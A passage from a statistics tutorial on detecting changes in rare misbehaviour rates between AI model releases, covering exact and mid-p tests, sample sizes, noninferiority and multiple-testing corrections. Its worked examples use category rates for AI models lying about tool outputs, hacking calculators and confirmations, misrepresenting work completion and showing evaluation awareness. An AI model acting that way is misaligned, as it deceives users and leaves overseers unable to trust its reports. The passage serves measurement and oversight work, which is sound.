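Tests based on the same normal approximation can produce false positives. If a category goes from no events to four in equal samples, the normal test gives p = 0.046, while the exact test gives 0.125, the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way. Gu, Ng and colleagues simulated five normal-approximation tests at the 5% level in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*. Where one expected count was a quarter of the other under the null hypothesis, two of the tests had false-positive rates of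 4% or less in every configuration with at least 11 events per unit of observation. Two others exceeded 5% in more than nine out of ten configurations. The approximation can therefore give too many or too few false positives, depending on the formula.

Resampling the data (the bootstrap) does not help, because resampling a set with no events always gives no events. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. A sample of 200,000 turns with only two flagged responses has much the same problem, because the precision depends on the number of events.

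### Exact, mid-p and Jeffreys methods

The exact test is too cautious. With 24 events in equal samples, a split of 6 to 18 has a p-value of 0.023 and a split of 7 to 17 has a p-value of 0.064. No possible split gives a p-value between these, so a test at the 5% level has an actual false-positive rate of 2.3%. This makes the test less sensitive, which matters when events are scarce.

The mid-p method counts only half the probability of the observed outcome. That lowers the p-value for 6 against 18 to 0.015 and for 7 against 17 to 0.043, so 7 against 17 now counts as a change. With exactly 24 events, the false-positive rate rises to 6.4%, above the 5% limit. But the total varies from sample to sample, and at some totals the mid-p rate is below 5%. Cousins and colleagues averaged over this variation and found that mid-p intervals for the ratio contained the true value in close to the stated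 share of samples. They recommend mid-p intervals except for people who need a strict guarantee, who should use the exact interval. In simulations by Gu and colleagues with equal expected counts, the exact test's false-positive rate was 4% or less in two thirds of configurations, while the mid-p rate was between 4% and 6% in all of them.

The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian interval that takes the middle 95% of a beta distribution for π with parameters X₁ + ½ and X₀ + ½. The added halves are the same correction as in Jeffreys smoothing. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* (Wei, Wang and Yin, 2022) compares it with the other intervals for vaccine trials, which also compare two small counts. With the total number of cases fixed, the paper calculates coverage for every true efficacy from 50% to 100% in steps of 0.1 percentage points.

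| Method | Ratio interval, 6 against 18 | Average coverage, 20 events | Lowest coverage, 20 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.14 to 9.2 | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| Mid-p | 1.23 to 8.3 | 96.2% | 93.5% |
| Jeffreys | 1.25 to 8.0 | 95.1% | 89.4% |
| Normal approximation to the log ratio | 1.19 to 7.6 | 96.4% | 87.0% |

The Jeffreys interval performs best on average, but with 20 cases its lower limit for efficacy was above the true value up to 8.2% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. In release tracking, this error would exaggerate an improvement. Wei and colleagues prefer the exact method once a trial has 60 cases, because the intervals are then almost equally wide. With fewer cases, they allow the mid-p method because its interval is narrower.

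A developer with something to gain from the result should use the exact method for its primary claims, and mid-p is reasonable for exploratory categories. Some exact tests do not fix the total, and according to *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019), the best of these are generally more powerful than conditional tests because their p-values come in finer steps. But they are harder to compute and explain, and mid-p recovers much of the power that conditional tests lose.

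### When the count is zero

If a behaviour has rate p, the probability of seeing none in n independent turns is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a developer who finds no instances of a behaviour in 10,000 turns has a 95% upper bound on its rate of 3/10,000, or 30 per 100,000. Half of the 20 categories in OpenAI's table had GPT-5.4 rates below that. A report of "none observed" should therefore always include the number of turns. Lowering the bound to 1 per 100,000 takes 300,000 turns with no instances.

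The 3 belongs to a one-sided bound. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail, which raises the 3 to 3.7.

Two releases can be compared even if one has zero events. Suppose a category goes from six events to none in equal samples. The exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)^6 = 0.03, and the interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from 0 to 0.85. The developer can say that the rate fell, but not that the behaviour was eliminated, because the true fall could be as small as 15%. If both releases have zero events, the interval runs from zero to infinity, so the developer knows that both rates are low but not which is lower.

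### How many turns a comparison needs

A sample-size formula follows from a convenient property of Poisson counts. Twice the square root of a count has a variance close to 1, whatever the mean, unless the mean is very small. Gu and colleagues include a test based on this transformation. Setting the expected difference between the transformed rates large enough for the test to detect it gives, approximately,

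N₀λ₀ = (1 + N₀/N₁) × (z₁ + z₂)² / [4(√R − 1)²]

Here N₀λ₀ is the expected number of events in the old release's sample, and R is the change the developer wants to detect. The value z₁ comes from the significance threshold and is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test. The value z₂ comes from the power and is 0.84 for 80%. For a doubling with equal samples, the result is 2 × 2.80² / (4 × 0.414²), or about 23 events.

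A developer testing 20 categories needs a stricter threshold for each. Dividing 5% by 20 gives 0.25%, which raises z₁ to 3.02 and the required number of events to about 44.

| True change | Baseline events, 5% threshold | Baseline events, 0.25% threshold | Turns per release at a baseline of 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 7 | 14 | 0.7 or 1.4 million |
| Doubles | 23 | 44 | 2.3 or 4.4 million |
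| Rises by half | 78 | 148 | 7.8 or 14.8 million |
| Halves | 46 | 87 | 4.6 or 8.7 million |

An improvement is harder to detect than a regression of the same proportion, because halving a rate leaves fewer events than doubling it. The number of turns needed is inversely proportional to the rate, so detecting a doubling from 50 per 100,000 takes only 46,000 turns per release at the 5% threshold.

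These figures are slightly optimistic for the exact test. In StatTools' online tables, which use a one-sided 5% threshold, detecting a doubling takes 17 baseline events under a normal approximation but 20 under the exact conditional test. Detecting a tripling takes about a third more events under the exact test than under the approximation.

By the same formula, OpenAI's samples of 200,000 turns from GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4 give 80% power to detect a doubling only if the old sample has at least about 15 expected events, or a rate of about 7.4 per 100,000. Four of GPT-5.2's 20 rates were below that. At the 0.25% threshold, the minimum is about 14 per 100,000, and nine rates were below it. For those categories, finding no significant change is only weak evidence that the rate stayed the same.

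Grading more turns from the new release helps only up to a point, because detecting a doubling at the 5% threshold requires about 11 expected events from the old release, however many new turns are graded. A developer should therefore keep enough old traffic to grade more of it later, as far as its privacy rules allow.

Some behaviours are too rare for any of these methods. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to produce such a failure, then correcting for the oversampling.

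### Running both models on the same prompts

So far the two samples have contained different conversations. A developer can instead give both models the same prompts, so that each prompt yields a pair of responses. Only the discordant pairs, where one response is flagged and the other isn't, provide evidence about which model is worse.

Let b be the number of prompts on which only the old model misbehaved and c the number on which only the new one did. If the models have equal rates, c follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability ½. This is the exact version of McNemar's test, and the arithmetic is the same as before.

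In the earlier example, suppose the 6 and 18 flagged responses came from the same 50,000 prompts. If no prompt caused both models to misbehave, then b = 6 and c = 18, and the p-value is still 0.023. If four prompts caused both to misbehave, only 2 and 14 discordant pairs remain, and the p-value falls to 0.004. If all six prompts that caused the old model to misbehave also caused the new one to, the discordant pairs number 0 and 12, and the p-value is 0.0005.

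The gain depends entirely on this overlap. For N prompts, the variance of the difference between the counts is approximately

N(p₀ + p₁ − 2p₁₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the two models' rates and p₁₁ is the probability that both misbehave on the same prompt. Suppose both models have a rate of 1 per 100,000. If that happens because each fails half the time on one prompt in 50,000, half of one model's failures will coincide with the other's, and pairing halves the variance. If each instead fails 1% of the time on one prompt in 1,000, only 1% will coincide and pairing achieves almost nothing. Pairing therefore helps with behaviours that particular prompts reliably provoke, and much less with failures that strike at random.

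Pairing can also help with common behaviours, though it may not change the conclusions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on the same 1,497 exam questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference between two models from about 0.016 to 0.013, but 5 of the 15 comparisons were significant at the 5% level with or without it.

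Mid-p is a particularly good choice for paired data. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and probabilities, with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, and the exact test's never exceeded 3.7%. In one of their medical examples, one child's condition changed in one direction and seven children's in the other, which gave an exact p-value of 0.070 and a mid-p value of 0.039. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact conditional test, but a developer may reasonably accept less power in return for a guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate.

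Pairing also requires the developer to replay old prompts, because users do not send the same conversation to two releases. A replay can differ from real use. Williams and colleagues used a replay to forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and production environments, such as tools that behave differently. A paired test in that replay could have compared two models precisely while missing most cases of the behaviour in both.

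### Showing that a release is no worse

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two releases are equally safe, because a developer could get one for nearly any rare behaviour by grading very few turns. To claim that the new release is no worse, the developer must first choose a noninferiority margin M, the largest ratio of the new rate to the old that it would accept. It must then reject the null hypothesis that the new rate is at least M times the old one. This means the upper limit of the 95% interval for the ratio must be below M, which is a one-sided test at 2.5%. The exact test works as before, with R set to M instead of 1 in the formula for π.

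OpenAI's approximate counts for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 show how the two questions can have different answers. With a margin of 1.5:

- Self-harm has a ratio of 0.74 and an interval of 0.35 to 1.73. The test detects no change, and the data do not show that GPT-5.4 is no worse, even though its observed rate is lower.
- Misrepresenting work completion has a ratio of 1.01 and an interval of about 0.9 to 1.1. The test again detects no change, but here the data do rule out a rise of half.
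- Fabricated facts has a ratio of 1.20 and an interval of about 1.1 to 1.3. The rate rose, yet the rise is within the margin.

The margin in this example is an illustration, chosen after OpenAI published the rates. A real margin has to be based on the harm involved and belongs in the tracking plan. Regulators set such limits for medicines. Wei and colleagues cite guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that a COVID-19 vaccine should have an estimated efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower confidence limit above 30%. This means the estimated ratio of the vaccinated group's infection rate to the placebo group's had to be at most 0.5, with the upper confidence limit below 0.7.

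Showing noninferiority takes even more data than detecting a doubling. If two releases have identical rates, a developer needs about 34 expected events in each to have 80% power to rule out a doubling, and about 97 to rule out a 50% increase. At a rate of 1 per 100,000 turns, that means 3.4 million and 9.7 million turns per release. For the rarest behaviours, it is more practical to set an absolute ceiling on the rate. A sample of 300,000 turns with no events bounds the new release's rate at 1 per 100,000, although it cannot show that the release is no worse than its predecessor.

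Poor measurement also makes noninferiority easier to claim. Suppose the true rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 100,000, but the grader wrongly flags another 10 per 100,000 in both releases. The measured rates are 11 and 12, a ratio of 1.09, so with a large enough sample the new release would fall well inside a margin of 1.5. Increases within the margin can also accumulate. If each of four successive releases has 1.5 times the rate of the one before, the last has about five times the original rate, so the plan should also compare each release with a fixed early baseline.

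## Correcting for dozens of categories at one release

The exact test controls the error in one behaviour category, but a release report covers 20 or more. Testing each at the 5% level leaves a good chance of flagging at least one change that isn't real. Corrections for multiple testing reduce that chance by requiring stronger evidence in each category. They differ in their guarantees, their assumptions about how the categories are related, and how many real changes they miss.

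### A worked example with assumed sample sizes

The rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 can show how the corrections behave. This example assumes that OpenAI graded either 50,000 or 500,000 turns from each release, which are not its real sample sizes. The counts below are each rate multiplied by the assumed sample size, rounded to the nearest whole number with halves rounded up. The p-values come from the exact two-sided test.

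| Behaviour category | Events in 50,000 turns | p-value | Events in 500,000 turns | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 33 → 103 | <0.0001 | 325 → 1,034 | <0.0001 |
| Confirmation hacking | 23 → 9 | 0.020 | 225 → 88 | <0.0001 |
| Calculator hacking | 6 → 18 | 0.023 | 55 → 176 | <0.0001 |
| Emotional reliance | 6 → 16 | 0.052 | 63 → 161 | <0.0001 |
| Hate | 9 → 20 | 0.061 | 89 → 195 | <0.0001 |
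| Fabricated facts | 134 → 161 | 0.13 | 1,339 → 1,612 | <0.0001 |
| Has evaluation awareness | 5 → 1 | 0.22 | 52 → 11 | <0.0001 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 25 → 17 | 0.28 | 245 → 173 | 0.0005 |
| Sexual content | 44 → 55 | 0.31 | 444 → 551 | 0.0008 |
| Claims background work | 8 → 4 | 0.39 | 80 → 42 | 0.0007 |
| Extremism | 0 → 2 | 0.50 | 4 → 23 | 0.0003 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 12 → 8 | 0.50 | 125 → 80 | 0.0020 |
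| Harassment | 28 → 32 | 0.70 | 280 → 317 | 0.14 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 4 → 6 | 0.75 | 36 → 62 | 0.011 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 128 → 130 | 0.95 | 1,280 → 1,296 | 0.77 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 122 → 123 | 1.0 | 1,220 → 1,234 | 0.79 |
| Self-harm | 3 → 2 | 1.0 | 25 → 19 | 0.45 |
| Violence | 6 → 7 | 1.0 | 57 → 69 | 0.33 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7 → 6 | 1.0 | 66 → 57 | 0.47 |
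| Mental health | 2 → 3 | 1.0 | 18 → 26 | 0.29 |

With 50,000 turns, three categories have p-values below 5%: lying about tools, confirmation hacking and calculator hacking. With 500,000 turns, 13 do. A real sample of 50,000 turns would not match the published rates this closely, so the 50,000-turn example illustrates the methods and does not predict what OpenAI would have seen.

### Bonferroni and Holm

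The Bonferroni correction divides the target error rate by the number of tests. To keep the family-wise error rate at 5% over 20 categories, the analyst declares a change only where the p-value is at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. With 50,000 turns, only lying about tools meets this threshold. With 500,000 turns, 12 categories meet it, but sexual content involving minors, with a p-value of 0.011, does not.

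This guarantee follows from the union bound, so it holds however the categories are related. If the tests are independent, the Šidák correction gives an exact threshold of 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or 0.00256. That is barely looser than the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, so there is little reason to assume independence.

Holm's procedure also works under any dependence, and it never declares fewer changes than Bonferroni:

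1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and declare a change in every category before it.

Suppose m₀ of the m categories have not changed. At most m − m₀ changed categories can come before the first unchanged one in the sorted list, so its threshold is at most α/m₀. By the union bound, the chance that any of the m₀ unchanged categories has a p-value below α/m₀ is at most α, so the chance of any false alarm is also at most α.

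In the 50,000-turn example, lying about tools passes Holm's first threshold, but confirmation hacking fails the second, 0.05/19 = 0.0026. With 500,000 turns, Holm gives the same 12 changes as Bonferroni, because the thirteenth-smallest p-value is above 0.05/8 = 0.00625. Holm is hardly more work, so there is no good reason to use plain Bonferroni for declaring changes.

### Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli

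The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the declared changes:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m.
3. Declare a change in the first k categories, including any that missed their own threshold along the way.

If the analyst declares a change in every category with a p-value of at most t, the unchanged categories produce at most about mt false positives on average, where m is the number of categories. BH uses the largest cutoff at which this number is no more than a share α of the changes declared. In the 50,000-turn example, a cutoff of 0.0227 would include the three categories with the smallest p-values. But 20 × 0.0227 is 0.45 false positives, or 15% of three, so the cutoff is too loose for a 10% false discovery rate. BH at 10% declares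 a change only in lying about tools.

With 500,000 turns, BH at 10% flags all 13 categories. The thirteenth-smallest p-value, 0.011, is far below its threshold of 13 × 0.10/20 = 0.065. This threshold is looser than the uncorrected 5% because BH limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged categories, and 12 near-certain changes keep that share low even when some doubtful ones are included.

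The 10% is an average over repeated use, so more than a tenth of the changes declared at a particular release can be false. The guarantee requires independent tests, or a form of positive dependence in which a high p-value in one category never makes low ones more likely in the others (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026, *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*). Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that dividing every BH threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m makes the procedure valid under any dependence. For 20 categories the divisor is 3.6, so Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) at 10% is the same as BH at 2.8%. e-BH, which replaces p-values with another measure of evidence called e-values, also allows any dependence, without the divisor.

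| Method | What it controls | Dependence allowed | Declared, 50,000 turns | Declared, 500,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, 5% | Error in each category separately | Any | 3 | 13 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | Chance of any false positive | Any | 1 | 12 |
| Holm, 5% | Chance of any false positive | Any | 1 | 12 |
| BH, 10% | Expected share of false positives | Independent or positive | 1 | 13 |
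| BY, 10% | Expected share of false positives | Any | 1 | 13 |

The 500,000-turn data show that the changes in confirmation hacking and calculator hacking were real, so every correction in the table missed two true findings at 50,000 turns. Using ten times as many turns improved detection far more than any choice of correction method.

Grosso and colleagues choose between the two error rates by how the result will be used. They use the false discovery rate for screening, where some false positives are acceptable because later work will catch them, and family-wise control for final claims, where the aim is to avoid any false positives. In release tracking, a list of categories for engineers to investigate is a screen, while a sentence in a press release about reduced deception is a final claim. The two rates can differ widely for long lists. If an analyst always declares 20 changes and exactly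 one is false each time, the false discovery rate is 5% but the family-wise error rate is 100%.

### What rarity does to a correction

Some categories in the 50,000-turn example had too few events to pass any of these corrections. If a category has n events across two equal samples, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^n, which occurs when all n come from one release. With five events, the minimum is 0.0625. A category needs at least 10 events to reach the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. Extremism has two, self-harm and mental health have five each, and evaluation awareness has six. These four categories cannot produce a false positive at that threshold, yet the Bonferroni correction is calculated as if each had a 0.25% chance of one.

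Tarone's adjustment leaves such categories out of the correction. The analyst finds the smallest number K for which at most K categories could reach a p-value of α/K, then uses α/K as the threshold. In the example K is 16, so the threshold rises from 0.0025 to 0.0031. This does not bias the result, because the analyst chooses K from each category's total number of events, without using which release they came from.

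Zhu and Guo (2017), in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data*, go further and use every p-value that each test could produce. Let Fᵢ(t) be the chance that category i, if unchanged, gets a p-value of t or less. For a continuous measurement this is t, but for small counts it is often much less. Their version of Bonferroni replaces m × p with

F₁(p) + F₂(p) + … + Fₘ(p)

and declares a change if the sum is at most 5%. Like the original, it holds under any dependence, and there is a Holm version too. For confirmation hacking, the ordinary Bonferroni-adjusted p-value is 20 × 0.020 = 0.40, while the sum is 0.19. That is still well short of 0.05, but the correction costs half as much.

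The gain can change which categories are flagged. Zhu and Guo apply the methods to nine skin reactions in a drug-safety trial, using the published counts but enlarging the two groups to 600 and 650 patients. The two most uneven reactions had 13 cases against 3 and 8 against 1, with p-values of 0.0098 and 0.017. Bonferroni flags neither, Tarone's method flags the first, and the new method flags both. Tarone's method also has a flaw that the new one avoids. Raising α can bring more categories into the count and so tighten the threshold, so a category can be flagged at an α of 4% but not at 5%.

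Their simulations suggest that the gains become small once the sample size is more than 50 times the number of tests. That rule does not carry over to rare misbehaviour, because the simulated events happened to 10% or 20% of patients. The AI example has 2,500 turns per category and still benefits. The gains depend on the number of events. With 500,000 turns, even extremism has 27 events, and Tarone's method gives the same threshold as Bonferroni.

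BH can also be highly conservative for counts, as Heller and Gur (2011) warn in *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests*. Heyse proposed replacing mt with the same sum of Fᵢ(t). In the 50,000-turn example, unchanged categories would produce 0.28 false positives on average at a cutoff of 0.0227, rather than the 0.45 used in BH. Since 0.28 is 9.4% of three declared changes, confirmation hacking and calculator hacking would pass at 10%.

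Heyse's procedure does not always keep the false discovery rate below its target. Döhler, Durand and Roquain (2017), in *Improving the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure for Discrete Tests*, changed the sum slightly and proved that the new versions do keep the rate below its target when the tests are independent. The step-down version checks the p-values in order, as Holm does, and replaces each Fᵢ(t) with Fᵢ(t)/(1 − Fᵢ(t)). In the example, the sum is 0.192 at confirmation hacking's p-value, where the limit is 0.2, and 0.289 at calculator hacking's, where the limit is 0.3, so both pass. The step-up version starts from the other end, as BH does, and uses a slightly larger adjustment. It declares only lying about tools.

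The step-down result depends on how one count is rounded. Confirmation hacking's rate of 45.0 per 100,000 corresponds to 22.5 events, and rounding down to 22 instead of up to 23 would leave lying about tools as the only discovery. The step-down and step-up versions also give different results here, so the tracking plan has to specify which to use.

The gain was modest on real drug-safety data. When Döhler and colleagues tested 2,446 drugs for an association with reports of amnesia, BH found 24 associations and the discrete versions found 27. The R package *DiscreteFDR* (2019) implements the procedures, and *A discrete modification of the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* (2016), also by Döhler, adapts BY to counts.

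### Overlapping categories

Some responses probably fall into more than one of OpenAI's categories. A grader could also count calculator hacking as lying about tools, which OpenAI defines as misstating tool outputs or inventing tool-backed results. Two of the three findings in the 50,000-turn example may therefore come partly from the same responses. Other pairs of categories can't overlap. For example, the definition of harassment excludes anything that counts as hate.

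When comparisons share data, Bonferroni and Holm remain valid but are stricter than necessary. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on shared questions and compared all six pairs. Without correction, 19% of runs had at least one false positive, compared with the 26% expected from six independent tests. Bonferroni reduced this to 4.2%. On real exam data, five pairs differed significantly at the 5% level before correction, and three still did after either correction. Arawjo warns against overly conservative corrections such as Bonferroni when comparisons share items and are strongly dependent.

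Resampling can measure the dependence instead of guarding against the worst case. The Westfall–Young method does this by shuffling:

1. Pool the graded responses from both releases, keeping all of each response's labels together.
2. Randomly reassign the release labels, moving all of one user's conversations together.
3. Recalculate the p-value in every category and record the smallest.
4. Repeat thousands of times. A category's adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles in which the smallest p-value was at least as small as the one that category really had.

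When a response counts in two categories, each shuffle moves it between releases in both at once, so overlap needs no separate correction. Small counts don't need one either, because each shuffle produces only p-values that are possible with those counts. If the 20 categories were independent, the adjusted p-value for confirmation hacking would be about 0.17, and overlap would usually lower it further. The tree-based scan corrects for its search in much the same way.

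Particle physicists use the same idea at a far larger scale. Grosso and colleagues describe a search at the Tevatron collider that scanned 5,036 distributions for unexpected bumps. The physicists ran the full search on simulated data with no new particle and recorded the strength of the strongest bump each time.

Shuffling assumes that the labels would be interchangeable if the model had not changed. If the new release attracted different users, a small adjusted p-value can reflect the change in users instead of the change in the model. Shuffling also requires response-level labels, so an outsider who has only the published rates must use Holm or BY.

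### Shrinking the estimates instead

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, object to the whole approach because they see little reason to believe that any true difference is exactly zero. Corrections protect against declaring a change when the true change is exactly zero, but two releases of a chatbot surely differ at least slightly on everything. Gelman and colleagues worry more about Type S errors, which get the sign of a difference wrong, and Type M errors, which get its magnitude badly wrong.

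Their alternative is a multilevel model, which treats the changes in all the categories as draws from one distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. Suppose the true changes have mean μ and standard deviation σ_θ, and one category has an observed change y with standard error σ_y. The model's estimate for that category is

(μ/σ_θ² + y/σ_y²) / (1/σ_θ² + 1/σ_y²)

The shrunken estimate for a category is a weighted average of its own result and the overall mean, so noisy results move most of the way to the mean and precise ones hardly move. Shrinkage divides the usual test statistic for comparing two categories with equal standard errors by √(1 + σ_y²/σ_θ²), where σ_y is the standard error of each result and σ_θ is the standard deviation of the true changes across categories. Differences between categories therefore rarely look significant when the true changes are all similar.

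Their simulation used a well-known study of coaching for a college admission test in eight schools. They drew true effects with a standard deviation of 5 points, added noise with standard errors between 9 and 18, and compared all 28 pairs of schools. Uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of runs, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The multilevel model found at least one significant difference in 5% of runs, and 89% of those differences had the right sign. The simulation drew the true effects from the kind of distribution the model assumes, which favours the model.

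The same method can be applied to the 50,000-turn example by taking the logarithm of each category's ratio, after adding half an event to each count. A simple fit gives a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The results for four categories are:

| Behaviour category | Ratio from smoothed counts | Ratio after shrinkage | Ratio of published rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
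| Calculator hacking | 2.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Confirmation hacking | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Extremism | 5.0 | 1.3 | 5.8 |

Lying about tools is the only category whose 95% interval excludes no change, which matches the results from Holm and BH. The model also gives a usable estimate for every category, and a claim that calculator hacking rose by a factor of 1.8 is harder to sensationalise than a tripling. But all four shrunken estimates are further from the published rates than the original estimates are. This example puts shrinkage at a disadvantage because its counts come from those same rates without any sampling noise. With real noise, shrinkage would reduce the error on average, though the estimate for the category that changed most can still be far off.

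Severe behaviours call for caution mainly because the model treats all categories as interchangeable before it is fitted to the data. It would therefore pull a rise in sexual content involving minors towards the average change, much of which comes from behaviours such as needless requests for confirmation. A developer could fit separate distributions for disallowed content and deceptive behaviour, but with around ten categories in each, it could not estimate the spread of either distribution well. For very small counts, the model should use the counts directly, because the logarithm of a ratio such as 2 to 0 is far from normally distributed.

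Gelman and colleagues accept classical corrections in some cases, such as a study of 2,000 Americans that reported more daughters among very attractive parents (p = 0.015). They count 20 possible comparisons, so the finding is not significant at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. Sex ratios hardly vary, so the null hypothesis is close to true. Similarly, a minor update aimed at one of 20 tracked misbehaviours may barely change the rates of the other 19. Where true differences are large, as with average test scores in American states, their model flags more differences than a false-discovery correction does.

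Corrections also do more for Type S errors than this critique suggests. A two-sided Bonferroni or Holm test that limits false changes to 5% also limits the chance of declaring any change in the wrong direction to 5%. (Gelman and colleagues also say that Bonferroni implicitly assumes independent tests, which is a mistake.)

### The case for reporting every result uncorrected

Other critics would keep the ordinary tests and drop the correction. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections*, calls it a fallacy to judge individual hypotheses by the error rate of a family. On this view, a developer who concludes that calculator hacking rose should consider the error rate of that test alone, which doesn't change when 19 other behaviours are also tested. The family-wise rate matters only to someone who wants to know whether any behaviour has changed. Corrections also give developers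 a reason to track fewer misbehaviours, since each one they add makes a change in any of the others harder to confirm.

The argument holds only if the developer would have reported calculator hacking whatever the result. If someone looks through 20 categories and announces the best improvement, the 5% false positive rate of a single test no longer applies, because they would have announced a different category if chance had made that one look best.

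Publishing all 20 results largely removes this problem, because readers can then adjust informally. Gelman and colleagues note that researchers often just remark that 20 tests at the 5% level should produce about one significant result by chance. With rare events, the expected number is even lower. For the 50,000-turn counts, exact tests on 20 unchanged categories would produce about 0.55 false positives on average, so three significant results are more notable than the 5% level suggests.

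A complete table of uncorrected p-values also lets anyone apply Holm, BH or BY. The developer should publish this table and use corrected results for anything it singles out in a summary or headline. Reporting adjusted p-values is better than reporting only a pass or fail. In Mandujano Reyes's data, one comparison passed under one sound analysis and narrowly failed under another, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033. Categories that pass also tend to have exaggerated estimates of the change, which a correction for testing does not fix, and their intervals need a separate adjustment.

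### Separate budgets for alarms and improvements

All of these methods treat a false rise and a false fall as equally bad, but the consequences for a developer are very different. After a false alarm about hate in the 50,000-turn example, someone would have to read about 20 flagged responses. A false claim of improvement can mislead customers and regulators, and may lead the developer to stop working on a behaviour that is as common as ever. A missed rise in a severe behaviour can leave people exposed to it for the life of the release.

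The developer can control errors separately for rises and falls, using one-sided tests for each. Suppose the plan allows a 20% false discovery rate for alarms, using BH, and a 5% family-wise error rate for claims of improvement, using Holm. With 50,000 turns, this plan raises four alarms: lying about tools, calculator hacking, emotional reliance and hate. The 500,000-turn data confirm all four. The strongest candidate for an improvement, confirmation hacking, has a one-sided p-value of 0.010, which is above the Holm threshold of 0.0025, so the developer can't claim any improvements. With 500,000 turns, the plan produces nine alarms and five claims of improvement. The ninth alarm, harassment, has a one-sided p-value of 0.07, and a developer who investigates it may well find nothing.

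Separate families also stop regressions from making improvements easier to claim. When BH at 10% pooled all 20 categories with 500,000 turns, it declared 13 changes, eight of them rises. It would also have declared a fall in a fourteenth category with a p-value of 0.06, mainly because so many other categories had changed.

The developer can divide a single 5% error budget unequally, giving more to the categories that matter most, and Bonferroni remains valid as long as the shares add up to 5%. Suppose the plan gives 2% to sexual content involving minors and divides the other 3% equally among the remaining 19 categories, or 0.16% each. With 500,000 turns, sexual content involving minors now passes, with a p-value of 0.011, but violent wrongdoing no longer does, because its p-value of 0.0020 is above the new cutoff of 0.0016. The developer has to set the shares before seeing any counts.

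A looser threshold cannot make up for too little data. With 50,000 turns, sexual content involving minors went from four events to six. The one-sided p-value is 0.38, which is too weak to flag under any sensible alarm budget. For a behaviour this rare and this serious, the developer should grade more turns or have people read every flagged response.

The error budget for a claim should depend on how the claim will be used, which varies with who makes it. An outside tester or competitor who publishes a list of a model's regressions gains attention from a falsely reported rise in misbehaviour, much as the developer benefits from a falsely reported fall. For the tester or competitor, a public claim of regression is the final claim, so it needs the strict budget.

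## Keeping error under control across successive releases

Correcting for 20 categories at one release does not control errors across releases. Holm's procedure at 5% allows a 5% chance of a false claim at each release. Over 20 independent releases in which nothing changes, the chance of at least one false claim rises to 64%.

Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) at each release does not control it over the whole history. Suppose a developer runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) at 10% at each of 20 releases, and only one behaviour ever changes, at a release where BH detects it. At each of the other 19, any change BH declares is false, and it has up to a 10% chance of declaring at least one. If those chances are the full 10% and independent, at least 56% of the changes declared over the whole history will be false on average. *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*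 (Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports the same effect in simulations with 3,000 hypotheses, where running BH at 5% on successive batches could give an overall FDR far above 5%.

Controlling FDR per release at 10% means that, on average, at most 10% of the changes declared in one system card are false. Controlling it over the whole history applies the same limit to all the changes the developer has announced so far, which matters to someone counting a company's reported improvements over two years. This does not protect each release, because many true discoveries in the past can keep the overall rate low even when most of the changes in a recent release are false.

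Most guarantees for the whole history also assume that the timing of the tally doesn't depend on the results. A developer that publishes a retrospective when its record looks good breaks this assumption. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) uses a stricter error rate called SupFDR, which is the expected value of the highest share of false findings that the list ever reaches.

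### A budget that discoveries refill

Online multiple testing sets a threshold α_t for the t-th test before its result arrives, using only earlier decisions. The simplest method, alpha-spending, fixes shares γ₁, γ₂, … in advance that add up to at most 1, and sets α_t = αγ_t. By the union bound, this controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence between the tests, but the thresholds shrink towards zero whatever the results.

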